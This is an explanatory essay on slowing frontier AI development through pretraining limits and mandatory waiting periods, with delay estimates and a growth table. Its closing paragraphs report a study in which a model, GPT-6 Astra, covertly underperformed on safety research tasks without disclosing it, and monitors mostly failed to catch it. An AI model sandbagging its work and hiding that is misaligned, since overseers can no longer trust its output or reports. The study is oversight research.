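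That omission matters because a company at its perplexity limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 score almost the same on text prediction, but by Kaplan's figures o1 is 15.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he considers possibly the more dangerous route. Perplexity scores also aren't comparable between companies, because each company measures perplexity on its own private text. That would let a company game its own score, whereas a drug company can't both choose what counts as a heart attack in its trial and judge the results itself.

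Anthropic has an interest in this argument because any limit will hurt some companies more than others. Still, the o1 example comes from OpenAI's own models. If the danger is AI speeding up AI research, limiting the research loop seems better targeted than limiting text prediction.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a legal waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own and is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This suggests investors didn't expect the delay to ruin the company, though one morning's share price is weak evidence.

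A waiting period works by lengthening every research cycle, so it hits fast cycles hardest. Under the formula in *Recursive Criticality*, if a small advantage multiplies by 1.5 each time around the loop, the most it can grow in a year is:

| Length of a cycle | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 11-fold | 7-fold | 3.4-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 6 months | 2.3-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold |

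If the same rule applied to everyone, a company that has automated its research well enough to finish a cycle in two months would lose most of its advantage over one that takes six. The rule would therefore slow the leader most and make its lead less likely to compound. That may be good for safety, but it gives the leader a reason to resist the rule unless it values the extra time for its own sake.

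Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. This assumes the rule covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept the rule up. The estimate for the six-week delay in pretraining is only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company continues its other research in the meantime. All these figures are very uncertain, but the ranking makes sense because short waits add up when they recur in every cycle, whereas the pretraining delay happens only once.

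None of this comes close to the time the companies say they want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two spent making AI systems reliably safe could greatly reduce the risk. No company has a lead that long. He therefore wants democratic governments to help companies coordinate, partly because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult, and then to seek an understanding with China. Lifland thinks many years are needed and that the American lead over China is far too short, so he would pause AI research soon and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

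Amodei also believes in a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works better when Anthropic is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practice, and that the standard at the "top" is still far too low. Recruitment probably spreads practices that are visible and easy to adopt, but it seems less likely to persuade a rival that is only two months behind to accept a three-month delay.

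The benefit of extra time also depends on how companies use it, and they increasingly plan to have AI do the safety research. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra did worse on some of this work without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when presented as capabilities research. If the same ratio held for all its work, three months of automated safety research would produce what a model without this gap could produce in less than two.

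The ratio probably doesn't hold in every case. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks the model could reasonably have openly refused some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap. But OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the problem, so a company could spend its entire lead on safety work without knowing how much of that work had been done properly.
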